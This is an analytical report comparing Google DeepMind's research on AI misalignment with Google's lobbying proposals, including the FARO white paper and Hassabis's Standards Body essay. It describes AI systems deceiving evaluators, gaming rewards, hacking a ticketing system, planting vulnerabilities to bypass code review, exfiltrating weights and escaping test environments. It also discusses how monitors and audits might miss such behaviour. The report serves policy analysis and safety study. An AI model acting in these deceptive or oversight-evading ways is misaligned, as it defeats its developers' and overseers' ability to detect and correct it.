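# Why Google's lobbying departs from Google DeepMind's risk research: three explanations and how to test them

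## Google DeepMind's risk research and Google's policy work

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds the Gemini family of AI models, and some of its researchers study how such models could cause harm, including harm to humanity as a whole. One danger they study is misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Google also puts considerable effort into lobbying governments on AI rules. In its lobbying, it has asked for light rules or one uniform set of rules, and has said little about misalignment. In this report, "the gap" means the difference between the risks described in the laboratory's research and the rules the company asks for.

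### Who does the research and who talks to governments

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Google bought the company in 2014. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own deep-learning group in California, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which is the largest subsidiary of Alphabet, a publicly traded holding company. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

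Google's global affairs office, run by the lawyer Kent Walker, handles most of the company's dealings with governments and writes to legislators and regulators in Google's name. The safety researchers work under Hassabis, not Walker, so some of the gap between their research and Google's lobbying could arise simply because the two departments have different jobs and readers.

That can't be the full explanation, because the departments' work overlaps. The laboratory employs its own governance specialists, including Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both sides of the company also published proposals in 2026 for regulating frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), Google in a June white paper and Hassabis in a July essay.

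### Four kinds of risk

Google DeepMind's fullest account of its thinking about risk is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a 145-page paper with thirty authors, including Legg and Dafoe. The paper addresses severe harm, which it defines as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The permanent destruction of humanity clearly qualifies, and a self-driving car crash does not, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. Shah and colleagues write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide where to draw the line between these cases.

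Shah and colleagues consider AI systems that would match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain when such systems will arrive but find it plausible that developers will build them by 2030, so they favour "anytime" safeguards, which engineers could quickly add to existing training methods. They also think it plausible that AI will start to automate AI research, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next. People would then have very little time to notice a problem and react. Shah and colleagues apply this concern to engineering, but it applies at least as much to legislation, which is usually slower.

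They sort the dangers into four areas:

| Risk area | Definition | Example | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | An AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure | Main subject |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | An AI system gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although it knows they are wrong | Main subject |
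| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so | An AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance | Out of scope: ordinary safety engineering should do most of the work |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any single one would not have prevented it | AI companions distract people from more genuine relationships | Out of scope: each problem needs its own approach, often new norms or institutions |

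The areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Shah and colleagues chose two of the four areas based on what a developer can do. Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, a person in one case and the AI system in the other, and adversaries look for holes in ordinary precautions. Mistakes involve no adversary, so testing and staged release should do much to reduce them. Shah and colleagues concede that structural risks are a much bigger category and much harder for an AI company to address. They therefore leave aside the dangers that most clearly call for public institutions. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but somebody else has to address those dangers.

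The definition of misalignment uses "knowingly" in a broad sense that doesn't require anything like a guilty conscience. A system "knows" about a reason for its behaviour if that reason is present in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it could never put the reason into words. A joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral is therefore a mistake, because the system had no information about the funeral. A loan-screening model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, because the bias is in the model itself.

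Misalignment has two sources in this account. In specification gaming, the developer rewards the wrong thing and the system learns to deliver it. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits everything it saw in training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that announced the paper, gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already have.

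The researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share, behaves well under evaluation, and deliberately takes power away from people to reach its goal. In one of their scenarios, a system writes software and its developers reward it for each change that goes live. Its goal becomes getting changes live, whether or not the code is good, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. As the developers grow confident in it, they reduce their oversight and give it more permissions, which it uses to plant a vulnerability that lets it release code without review.

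Shah and colleagues do not present this as a forecast. They consider it very likely that more capable models will learn to plan, and they call specification gaming very common. They are less sure that a badly learned goal would lead to a harmful long-term goal. They rate that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and had seen no example of it at the time of writing. So the research describes a grave danger of unknown probability, and it can be used to argue either for early rules or for waiting.

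### What the researchers ask of governments

Shah and colleagues discuss the role of government only briefly, but they call technical work "only half of the picture" and governance "equally if not more important". Their reason is competition. If only one developer keeps dangerous capabilities away from criminals, the criminals will use another developer's system. One company's restraint may also achieve little if an incautious rival races ahead. They want wide agreement on common standards, because rivalry between companies could otherwise set off a "race to the bottom on safety".

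However, agreeing on standards falls well short of passing a law, and the paper leaves the details of governance out of scope. It also warns that premature regulation can backfire, and cites the deregulation of American airlines, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. For most risks, it prefers releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and then tightening the safeguards. It makes an exception for severe harm, because waiting for proof could mean acting only after a catastrophe, but it accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. Google's lobbyists could fairly cite the passage on airlines, but they would have more trouble with the exception, since misalignment is one of the two dangers it covers.

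Dragan and colleagues went slightly further in the blog post, calling a coordinated international approach to governance "critical". Legg, one of its four authors and the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, was blunter in an interview for Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, published the same week. He said AGI would be a very powerful technology "and it can and should be regulated", but did not say by whom or how. He also said that safety had become a bad word "in a certain political sphere", though not among researchers. A few weeks earlier, however, Pichai had told heads of government at the AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out", as Axios recalled in the same article. The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, but a minister who heard only Pichai's would not have known that Legg wanted AGI regulated.

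### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's commitments about its own conduct are in its Frontier Safety Framework rather than in its research papers, which are not binding. The framework is its published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. Google DeepMind issued the first version in May 2024 and released new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

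The policy defines a critical capability level as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. Staff test models during development and set an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level to give early warning. If a model reaches the critical level, they must write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal review body must approve the safety case before release. The policy sets critical levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for the acceleration or automation of AI research.

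Misalignment entered this scheme slowly. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the September version (3.0), it has one page, which the laboratory labels "illustrative only". The page describes two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out intermediate steps towards a goal:

- At the first level a model understands its own situation, and can get round basic oversight, well enough that nobody can rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The suggested safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.
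- At the second level the model could do this even with the monitor running. In place of a safeguard there is a note that research continues.

Google DeepMind set no test for either level to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The same version did tighten a related rule, extending the safety case requirement to large-scale use inside Google of models that can speed up AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that such models also carry misalignment risks, because the company is likely to build them into its own development work.

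Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made misalignment part of the working procedure. It keeps the description of the first level almost word for word but renames it the Stealth and Situational Awareness tracked capability level. Once a model reaches this level, the laboratory commits to assess the misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company, and to add safeguards if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. Version 3.1 removes the second level and places the most serious misalignment risks under the critical levels for AI research.

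This is an advance on an illustration, but it has limits. A tracked level ranks below a critical one. It marks harm that is "significant but not severe" and does not trigger a safety case. The laboratory may also release a model at this level without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. Still, the procedure is in use. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a chapter of about thirty pages on loss of control, with a separate assessment of whether the model cheats, games its instructions or oversteps them. By late 2026, then, Google DeepMind was checking a commercial product for misalignment.

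Google makes all these judgements itself. The governance section of version 3.1 is three sentences long. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and the external accountability limited, but rates the update as a whole an improvement. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the authorities where that would help. When staff judge the risk of misuse, they may consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release adds little danger. A careless rival can therefore lower the standard Google must meet under its own policy. Google DeepMind states in both versions that certain safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. A binding rule, meaning a requirement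 backed by a penalty or by the power to block a product, is one obvious way to bring that about, but the framework contains no request for one.

### The channels of lobbying

Any such request would have to appear in Google's dealings with governments, which take place through several channels and leave evidence of varying quality.

Consultation responses are the most informative source on a company's general attitudes, because the company signs the text and chooses what to stress. A ministry or agency publishes questions, and companies send written answers, which usually become public. If an answer leaves out misalignment, the omission is evidence of the company's attitude when the questions concern the risks of advanced AI, but very weak evidence when they concern copyright.

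Companies write to legislators, committees or governors about particular bills, typically to support them, oppose them or ask for amendments. Such letters show what Google would accept when a specific rule is under consideration.

Public records reveal less about registered lobbying. US federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which issues and bills they worked on and which institutions they contacted, but not which side they took. A filing can therefore show that Google lobbied on a bill, but not what the company wanted.

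Trade associations' positions are the hardest to interpret. Google belongs to several associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and they often oppose bills on which individual members stay silent. An association's position may be a compromise that no member would have written alone, so it is weaker evidence of Google's views than a letter from Google itself. It is still some evidence, since members pay fees and can object. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, is a different kind of body. Dragan and colleagues mention it as a place where developers work out and share good safety practice.

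Three explanations could explain why Google has asked governments for so little to prevent misalignment, even though its own researchers describe it as a possible route to severe harm. The commercial explanation is that rules would cost Google money or slow it down against its rivals. The research-problem explanation is that Google sincerely believes that misalignment must be solved by research and that governments cannot yet regulate it well. The international-deferral explanation is that Google wants binding rules to come from international bodies, and so resists or postpones them elsewhere.

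## What the gap consists of, and how it changed in 2026

The gap between Google DeepMind's research and Google's requests to governments has three parts, which do not always change together. Omission means a risk in the research is missing from Google's policy papers. Opposition means Google resists binding rules. Weakness means Google accepts a rule, but the rule would not address the risk.

A company can show any one of these without the others. It could describe misalignment to legislators at length but oppose every bill on the subject. It could omit misalignment entirely while asking for a strict regulator of biological risks. Or it could name misalignment and support a law on it, but propose a test that any deceptive system would pass.

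An explanation that accounts for one part of the gap may fail for another. Compliance costs give a company a reason to oppose a rule, but they do not explain silence about misalignment, since discussing it in a white paper creates no compliance costs. (It might alarm customers or invite expensive rules, but those are different commercial motives and need their own evidence.) If Google believes that nobody can yet test reliably for misalignment, that would explain why its proposals contain no such test, but not why it wants audit reports on other risks to stay confidential. A preference for international rules would explain why Google resists American state laws, but not why, when it proposes a national regulator, it includes some of the risks in its research and omits others.

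### March 2025: voluntary testing and no mention of misalignment

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Google submitted the twelve-page document on March 13, 2025, a few weeks before Google DeepMind published its long paper on AGI safety. Google told the administration that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does.

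Google's main request about frontier models was for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It argued that differing state rules would slow AI development, and called them "a chaotic patchwork" in a blog post about the response. It asked for few binding federal requirements to replace them. It suggested that the Commerce Department create voluntary technical evaluations, draw up guidelines for security and responsible scaling, and research safety benchmarks. Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. That sentence is in a passage about foreign regulation, but its wording covers any government.

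Google supported some government testing. It wanted federal agencies to be able to evaluate frontier models where they have special expertise, and it named national security, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also wanted other countries to accept the results, so that a developer tested by its home government would not be tested again abroad. The response therefore covers severe harm, but only harm that people cause by misusing AI. It never uses the terms "misalignment" or "loss of control", and it uses "alignment" to mean agreement between countries. It mentions AGI once, as a reason for the government to secure American leadership and national security.

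The passage on legal responsibility also omits the case of a model that causes harm against the wishes of its developer, the business that deploys it, and its users. Google proposed dividing responsibility among these parties according to who has the most control over each step in an AI system's life, and said that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers. Under the control test, the developer would probably be responsible for harm caused by such a model, since it trained the model, but Google did not draw that conclusion.

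The omission is only moderately strong evidence about Google's attitude. The administration had asked how to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and a company could reasonably answer that question without discussing misalignment. But Google chose to list the dangers of frontier models, and misalignment would have fitted on that list.

Less than six weeks later, Google was quite open about misalignment in a report (Google, 2025) to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which monitors how AI companies apply a G7 code of conduct. Google described its capability thresholds for "deceptive alignment", explained that automated monitoring might catch deceptive behaviour, and reported that it tests whether models can spread copies of themselves (self-proliferation). The OECD had asked how companies identify and manage risks, so Google was describing its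 own practice rather than requesting anything. Google evidently does not hide misalignment from officials, but it leaves the subject out of what it asks them to do.

### June 2026: a regulator for frontier models

On June 25, 2026, Google published a much more ambitious proposal. Walker (2026) presented it as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) divides AI policy in two. For widely used applications such as chatbots, Google wants governments to apply existing laws and amend them where necessary. For frontier models, it suggests a new body, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO).

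The FARO would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. One of Google's models for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on the FARO's board, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. Industry funding could let it offer salaries that attract AI experts. It could also adapt faster than legislation. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Walker said that models advance every few months, while a rule written into law may stay fixed for years (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

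A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, Google would accept a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which some existing rules use. But it considers computing power a poor measure of danger and wants to replace the threshold soon with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in creating CBRN weapons.

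Members would then have these duties:

1. Publish a safety framework of their own and follow it. It would set tiered risk thresholds with matching safeguards, protect unreleased model weights, and provide for incident response and internal oversight.
2. Hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed the framework. Google calls this a procedural audit.
3. Attest to the FARO, before releasing a materially new frontier model, that they followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
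4. Submit models to substantive audits, in which auditors would judge the models against technical standards. This would come only in the longer term, once the FARO had adopted such standards.

Companies would also notify the federal government of models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security fields, and give it early access to them.

Google wants protections for audited companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (the summaries developers publish with their models). A company could address the findings and submit a plan for corrections before the auditor finalised the report. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Google's reasons are that outsiders could misuse security findings and that companies need to protect their intellectual property.

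It is hard to tell how binding all this would be. Google cites as models several bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", and it wants the FARO to enforce safety measures. But it describes most duties as things a FARO or a company "could" do, and it specifies no penalty for a false attestation. Walker described the audits as voluntary. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five developers' proposals in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and interpreted Google's as a certification system that gives the government no discretionary power to block a model. Anthropic, by contrast, asks for an agency that could block a release, while Meta rejects any review before release. Google's position is between theirs, since it accepts that a regulator should exist and eventually have binding rules but leaves most of those rules for later.

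### What the FARO would miss

The white paper never uses the terms "misalignment", "loss of control" or "AGI". The word "deceptive" occurs once, in a passage about misleading images and video. Google also writes that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out" on the benefits of AI, a point Pichai had made in Paris the year before.

Google's proposed test for FARO membership covers only CBRN and cyberattacks, two of the four risk domains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. This is odd, because Google says it drew on the laboratory's experience with the framework, and it links to that version. The test leaves out AI research, although Google DeepMind warns that a model's skill at such research could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which seems like a matter for a regulator.

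There are some reasons to think that the omission matters less than it seems:

- A capability test can be useful whoever directs the model. A cyberattack can result from misuse or from misalignment, and a model that cannot hack is less dangerous in both cases.
- The membership test decides which companies the FARO regulates, not everything that it may regulate. Google would let it adopt other safety rules, based for instance on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum. Nothing in the proposal would prevent a rule on misalignment.
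- A procedural audit covers whatever a company's own framework covers. Google's framework includes a procedure for misalignment, so an auditor would have to check whether Google had followed it.

The last of these matters most in practice, but it also shows the scheme's weakness. A developer's model might behave well under evaluation but pursue a different goal when it detects no supervision. If the developer's framework doesn't require anyone to look for this, the auditor will find that the company followed its framework, the company can truthfully attest that it did, and the FARO would have no reason to suspect a problem. Google would face a stricter check than a rival with a less demanding framework, and it could relax that check by revising its policy. A common rule on misalignment would hold both companies to the same standard, which auditing each company against its own promises cannot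 do.

Substantive audits could be better, but only if someone wrote a standard for misalignment, because safeguards against misuse do not automatically protect against it. To prevent misuse, a developer can vet its users and watch for suspicious requests. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend treating the AI system itself as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A company could be excellent at keeping criminals out and still give a misaligned model far too much access to the company's computers.

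Another weakness is that the attestation would be tied to release, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months before then. Google DeepMind's own policy covers high-risk internal uses, and the yearly audit might catch a breach of that policy, but possibly long after it happened.

Walker's preference for "regulating outputs, not inputs" causes a similar problem. In the white paper, Google applied this principle to everyday uses of AI. Walker extended it to the frontier when he and Frazier discussed whether a FARO might discourage new research. He argued that regulators should agree on goals and let engineers decide how to reach them, which is sensible when anyone can recognise a bad result. But deceptive alignment is dangerous because the results look good for a long time. A regulator would need evidence about how the model reasons or how it behaves when it detects a chance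 to cheat. It is unclear whether such evidence counts as an input or an output, and Google has not said.

Keeping audit reports confidential is easier to justify for some risks than for others. A report on how a model evades its biological safeguards could help a terrorist. A finding that a model deceives its testers would be far less useful to criminals, and very useful to other developers and to legislators. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, wants the FARO to publish summaries of audit findings, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. He also wants a majority of its board to represent the public interest, since the regulated companies would supply its money and much of its knowledge. It would also help if Google clarified whether the final report would still record a problem that the company had fixed, because without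 that record the FARO would learn little about how often problems occur.

Gondwe mainly objects to the division of harms into a frontier class that deserves a new institution and an everyday class that existing law can handle. He worries about what happens to the everyday harms, such as local newsrooms slowly losing income as chatbots summarise their reporting. The division also leaves out misalignment, in which an AI system works against its own developer, because Google describes the frontier class in terms of national security, with human attackers in mind, and the everyday class in terms of consumers, workers and creators.

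Drafting alone can't explain the omission, because Walker had a chance to correct it. In the interview published on July 28, 2026, Frazier asked him about an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, and said that loss of control had gone from a hypothetical scenario to headline news. Frazier asked whether the moment called for something more drastic than a FARO, such as a kill switch. They discussed this several times. Walker said that the stakes were high, that the industry had no consensus on what good standards would be, and that the FARO would complement classified government testing of CBRN and cyber risks. He also mentioned building safety into models by design, but proposed no measure aimed at loss of control. His remark about standards is at least a reason for caution and fits the research-problem explanation, but it doesn't explain why he responded to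 a question about loss of control by discussing CBRN and cyber risks.

### July 2026: Hassabis proposes a Standards Body

Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, asked for considerably more in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US-led testing organisation, which he called a Standards Body. It resembles the FARO in that Hassabis cites FINRA as a model, wants industry to fund most of it and the federal government to oversee it, and would identify frontier models by their capabilities.

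The main difference is that the Standards Body would test models from the start. It would design the tests and run them with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories in areas relevant to national security. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis writes that once the tests had proved effective and robust, a formal requirement "could quickly follow". This binding rule would require frontier models, open or closed and from any country, to pass the tests before deployment in the United States.

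Hassabis expects the Standards Body to develop tests with the laboratories at first, but eventually to write its own and keep them secret so that developers cannot tune their models to the questions. He would replace outdated tests often, perhaps every quarter. Under the FARO, by comparison, the auditor would start by reading a company's documents.

Hassabis's essay covers misalignment but, like the white paper, does not use the word, so a word search alone would not distinguish the two. He writes that developers will need safeguards to "maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", meaning AI systems that act on their own and help to build their successors. He suggests testing AI agents for attempts to get round safety guardrails and for "signs of deception". He also wants models to write out their reasoning in a form that people can read. Shah and colleagues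 count deception, scheming and active loss of control as forms of misalignment.

These tests would not solve the problem. Hassabis lists deception as one thing the Standards Body could test for, but he sets no pass mark. A system that deceives people well will also try to hide its deception during a test, and he does not explain how testers would deal with that. His tests, like the FARO's attestations, would come before release and could miss dangerous use inside a company. Still, a model that failed would face a definite consequence once the tests became compulsory.

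The essay also proposes that the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. This conflicts with Google's statement in March 2025 that governments should generally not put checkpoints on model development. The FARO doesn't strictly conflict with that statement, since its main checkpoint comes at release.

This reflects a different view of competition. In 2025 Google told the administration that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global AI competition. In the white paper, Google wanted the FARO's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Hassabis describes the race itself as a danger because capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and he thinks the field isn't giving itself enough time to get the next step right.

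Hassabis seems to have meant the essay as a plan to be carried out. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. He told Axios that he wanted the new body to have a board with an independent majority and, ideally, to be operating before the end of the year.

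### Which parts of the gap changed

The table sets the three documents against the risk areas in the laboratory's research.

| Risk area | Google, March 2025 response | Google, June 2026 white paper | Hassabis, July 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | CBRN and cyber risks; voluntary federal evaluations | CBRN and cyber risks decide which companies join the FARO; audits of procedure, later of substance | Cyber, biological and nuclear risks; voluntary tests, later compulsory |
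| Misalignment | Absent | Absent; audits would reach it only if a company's framework or a later FARO rule did | Deception, evasion of guardrails and control of self-improving systems; tests suggested |
| Mistakes | Rules for each sector, in proportion to the risk | Mostly existing law, with new federal rules on chatbots and children | Not discussed separately |
| Structural risks | Changes in employment, to be met with training | Jobs, information integrity and the income of creators; existing law and targeted policies | The race between companies and countries; a coordinated slowdown if necessary |

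Google's opposition to regulation narrowed in 2026. Over fifteen months, it went from asking for voluntary evaluations to proposing a regulator that could enforce rules. It may have softened on state laws as well. In its white paper, Google mentions its support for some of them and says only that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. Pielemeier and colleagues find no explicit position on preemption in the white paper. Google's position is hard to determine because a federal lead could take the form of preemption, and Google did not withdraw its earlier request for it.

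Google may also not wait for much government involvement. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were planning their own standards body without government oversight. Such a body might be a useful first step, but it would lack the backing of a government agency, which made the FARO more than an industry group.

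As Google's opposition to regulation narrowed, the weakness of the rules it proposed became more important. In March 2025 Google was proposing hardly any binding rules whose strength anyone could assess. By June 2026 it was proposing a detailed one, but that rule would do little to expose a misaligned model unless the developer had already decided to look for misalignment.

Google's own white paper still omits misalignment. It discusses jobs, children, electricity, privacy and copyright, so lack of space is not a convincing excuse.

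Whether the omission remained in Google's position as a whole depends on how much weight to give Hassabis's essay. He published it on his own Substack page, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto", but he signed it as head of Google DeepMind and briefed governments on its contents, so it is more than a private opinion. Pielemeier and colleagues list the white paper as their only source for Google's position, although they use essays by the chief executives of Anthropic and Meta for those companies. This is reasonable, because Hassabis runs only a unit of Google. His essay is good evidence that the head of the laboratory wants governments to test for deception, but much weaker evidence that Google does.

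## Commercial self-interest and rivalry after ChatGPT

Google is a company, and companies commonly resist regulation of their own products. That makes the commercial explanation the obvious one, but in such a general form it would fit almost anything Google did. It is easier to test as four premises, each of which could be false:

1. Rules on frontier models would reduce Google's profits by adding costs, delaying products or letting rivals get ahead.
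2. The people who decide what Google asks of governments give those losses a lot of weight.
3. They give less weight to the harm a misaligned model could do, because most of it would fall on people outside the company.
4. If strict rules had cost Google nothing, it would have asked for them.

The first premise is almost certainly true of any reasonably strong rule. The fourth is the hardest to check, and the explanation depends on it. Google could expect a rule to cost it money and still oppose it mainly because it thought the rule was useless.

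The premises alone do not explain Google's silence about misalignment. Google may have feared alarming customers or inviting expensive laws, but it openly discussed deceptive alignment with the OECD in 2025, so it can't have considered the subject too dangerous to raise with officials.

### Three mechanisms

Self-interest could shape Google's lobbying in three ways, and they predict different conduct.

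Google might want to avoid compliance costs, such as the price of audits and the revenue it loses when a test delays a release. If so, it would oppose any costly rule, even one that cost every competitor just as much.

Google might instead fear falling behind its rivals. In that case it would oppose a rule that bound only Google but welcome one that also bound every rival, since it could then slow down without falling behind.

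Google might instead want to protect a leading position, in which case it would favour rules that start-ups and developers of open-weight models find hard to meet. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more revenue than a start-up can. Open-weight models can be downloaded and modified by anyone, so their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release.

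| Mechanism | Rule that binds only Google | Costly rule that binds every rival | Rule that small or open-weight rivals find hard to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding compliance costs | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose if it is costly for Google |
| Fear of falling behind | Oppose | Welcome | Welcome if it also binds the strongest rivals |
| Protecting a leading position | Oppose | Depends on who bears the cost more easily | Favour |

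Google's attitude to a rule that bound only Google is therefore no evidence of which mechanism was at work, but its attitude to a costly rule that bound everyone is more informative.

### A two-company example

Fierce competition can give a company a reason to support regulation, though people often assume the opposite. Suppose two AI companies each choose between caution (taking time over safety) and racing. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its share of any disaster.

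| | Company B is cautious | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by being cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious would not solve it, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

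Suppose a government makes caution compulsory and enforces the rule, and complying costs each company 0.5. Each then gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 instead of 1. The companies would gain from any such rule that cost them less than 2 each. Rivalry alone therefore does not explain why a company would oppose a rule that covers everyone.

The outcome depends heavily on enforcement. Suppose a company that secretly races saves the 0.5 but faces an expected penalty of *p*. If its rival complies, the company gets 4 − *p* by cheating and 2.5 by complying. If its rival cheats, it gets 1 − *p* by cheating and −0.5 by complying. Either way, complying is better only if *p* is greater than 1.5. If inspectors caught one cheat in four, the fine would have to be more than 6, which is more than the company could win by racing. This is a serious problem for a rule on deceptive alignment, which is hard to detect even for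 a developer looking for it.

A company might still oppose a common rule because it expects the rule to cost more than 2 or expects to win the race. It might also doubt that anyone could enforce the rule, or think that the danger is small, in which case a race between the two companies would not be much worse than caution. The first two reasons are commercial, but the last two are beliefs about testing and risk that a company could hold sincerely.

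### A competitor outside the rule

The result can change if the law does not bind a strong competitor. Suppose an American law binds Google and its American rivals but not a Chinese developer, which keeps racing. Google then gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 against that developer, whereas it would have got 1 by racing.

Google competes with both kinds of rival, so whether it should support the law depends on how much each matters. If *s* is the share of Google's prospects that depends on the contest with the outsider, Google's expected payoff is 2.5(1 − *s*) − 0.5*s*, or 2.5 − 3*s*, with the law and 1 without it. Google therefore gains from the law if *s* is below one half. For example, it should support the law if *s* is one quarter, which gives it 1.75, and oppose the law if *s* is three quarters, which gives it 0.25.

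In March 2025, Google told the Trump administration that policy would decide a global AI competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that passage as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

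Abiri also objects that a lead in AI does not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. In the two-company example, a short-lived lead would make racing alone worth less than 4. If it were worth less than 3, neither company would want to race against a cautious rival, and each would stay cautious if assured that the other would. But a small gap also helps Google's case, because a Chinese developer that is close behind could soon overtake a company that slowed down. Abiri gives good reasons to doubt the argument from foreign competition, but he does not show that Google doubts it, since people often believe arguments that benefit them.

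Legislators can also apply a rule to some foreign developers. Hassabis's proposal would require models from any country to be tested before they are deployed in the United States. A Chinese developer could still race at home, but it could not use an untested model to take Google's American customers.

### What Hassabis told his biographer

The best evidence about the motives of the laboratory's leaders comes from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis and also interviewed his rivals, business partners and an estranged co-founder, according to the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

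About five months after the release of ChatGPT, around the time Google merged its two AI laboratories, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Mallaby concludes that ChatGPT's popularity destroyed the incentive to release AI gradually. *Book Review*, a review of the biography, describes conduct by Google that fits this conclusion. Google had not prepared for ChatGPT and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, which was unreliable. The review also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called Hassabis the only person he had met who was more competitive than himself.

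So the people building Google's AI almost certainly feared falling behind. But Hassabis was talking about products, and he did not run Google's lobbying. Fear of falling behind alone also would not have given Google a reason to oppose rules that slowed OpenAI and Microsoft too.

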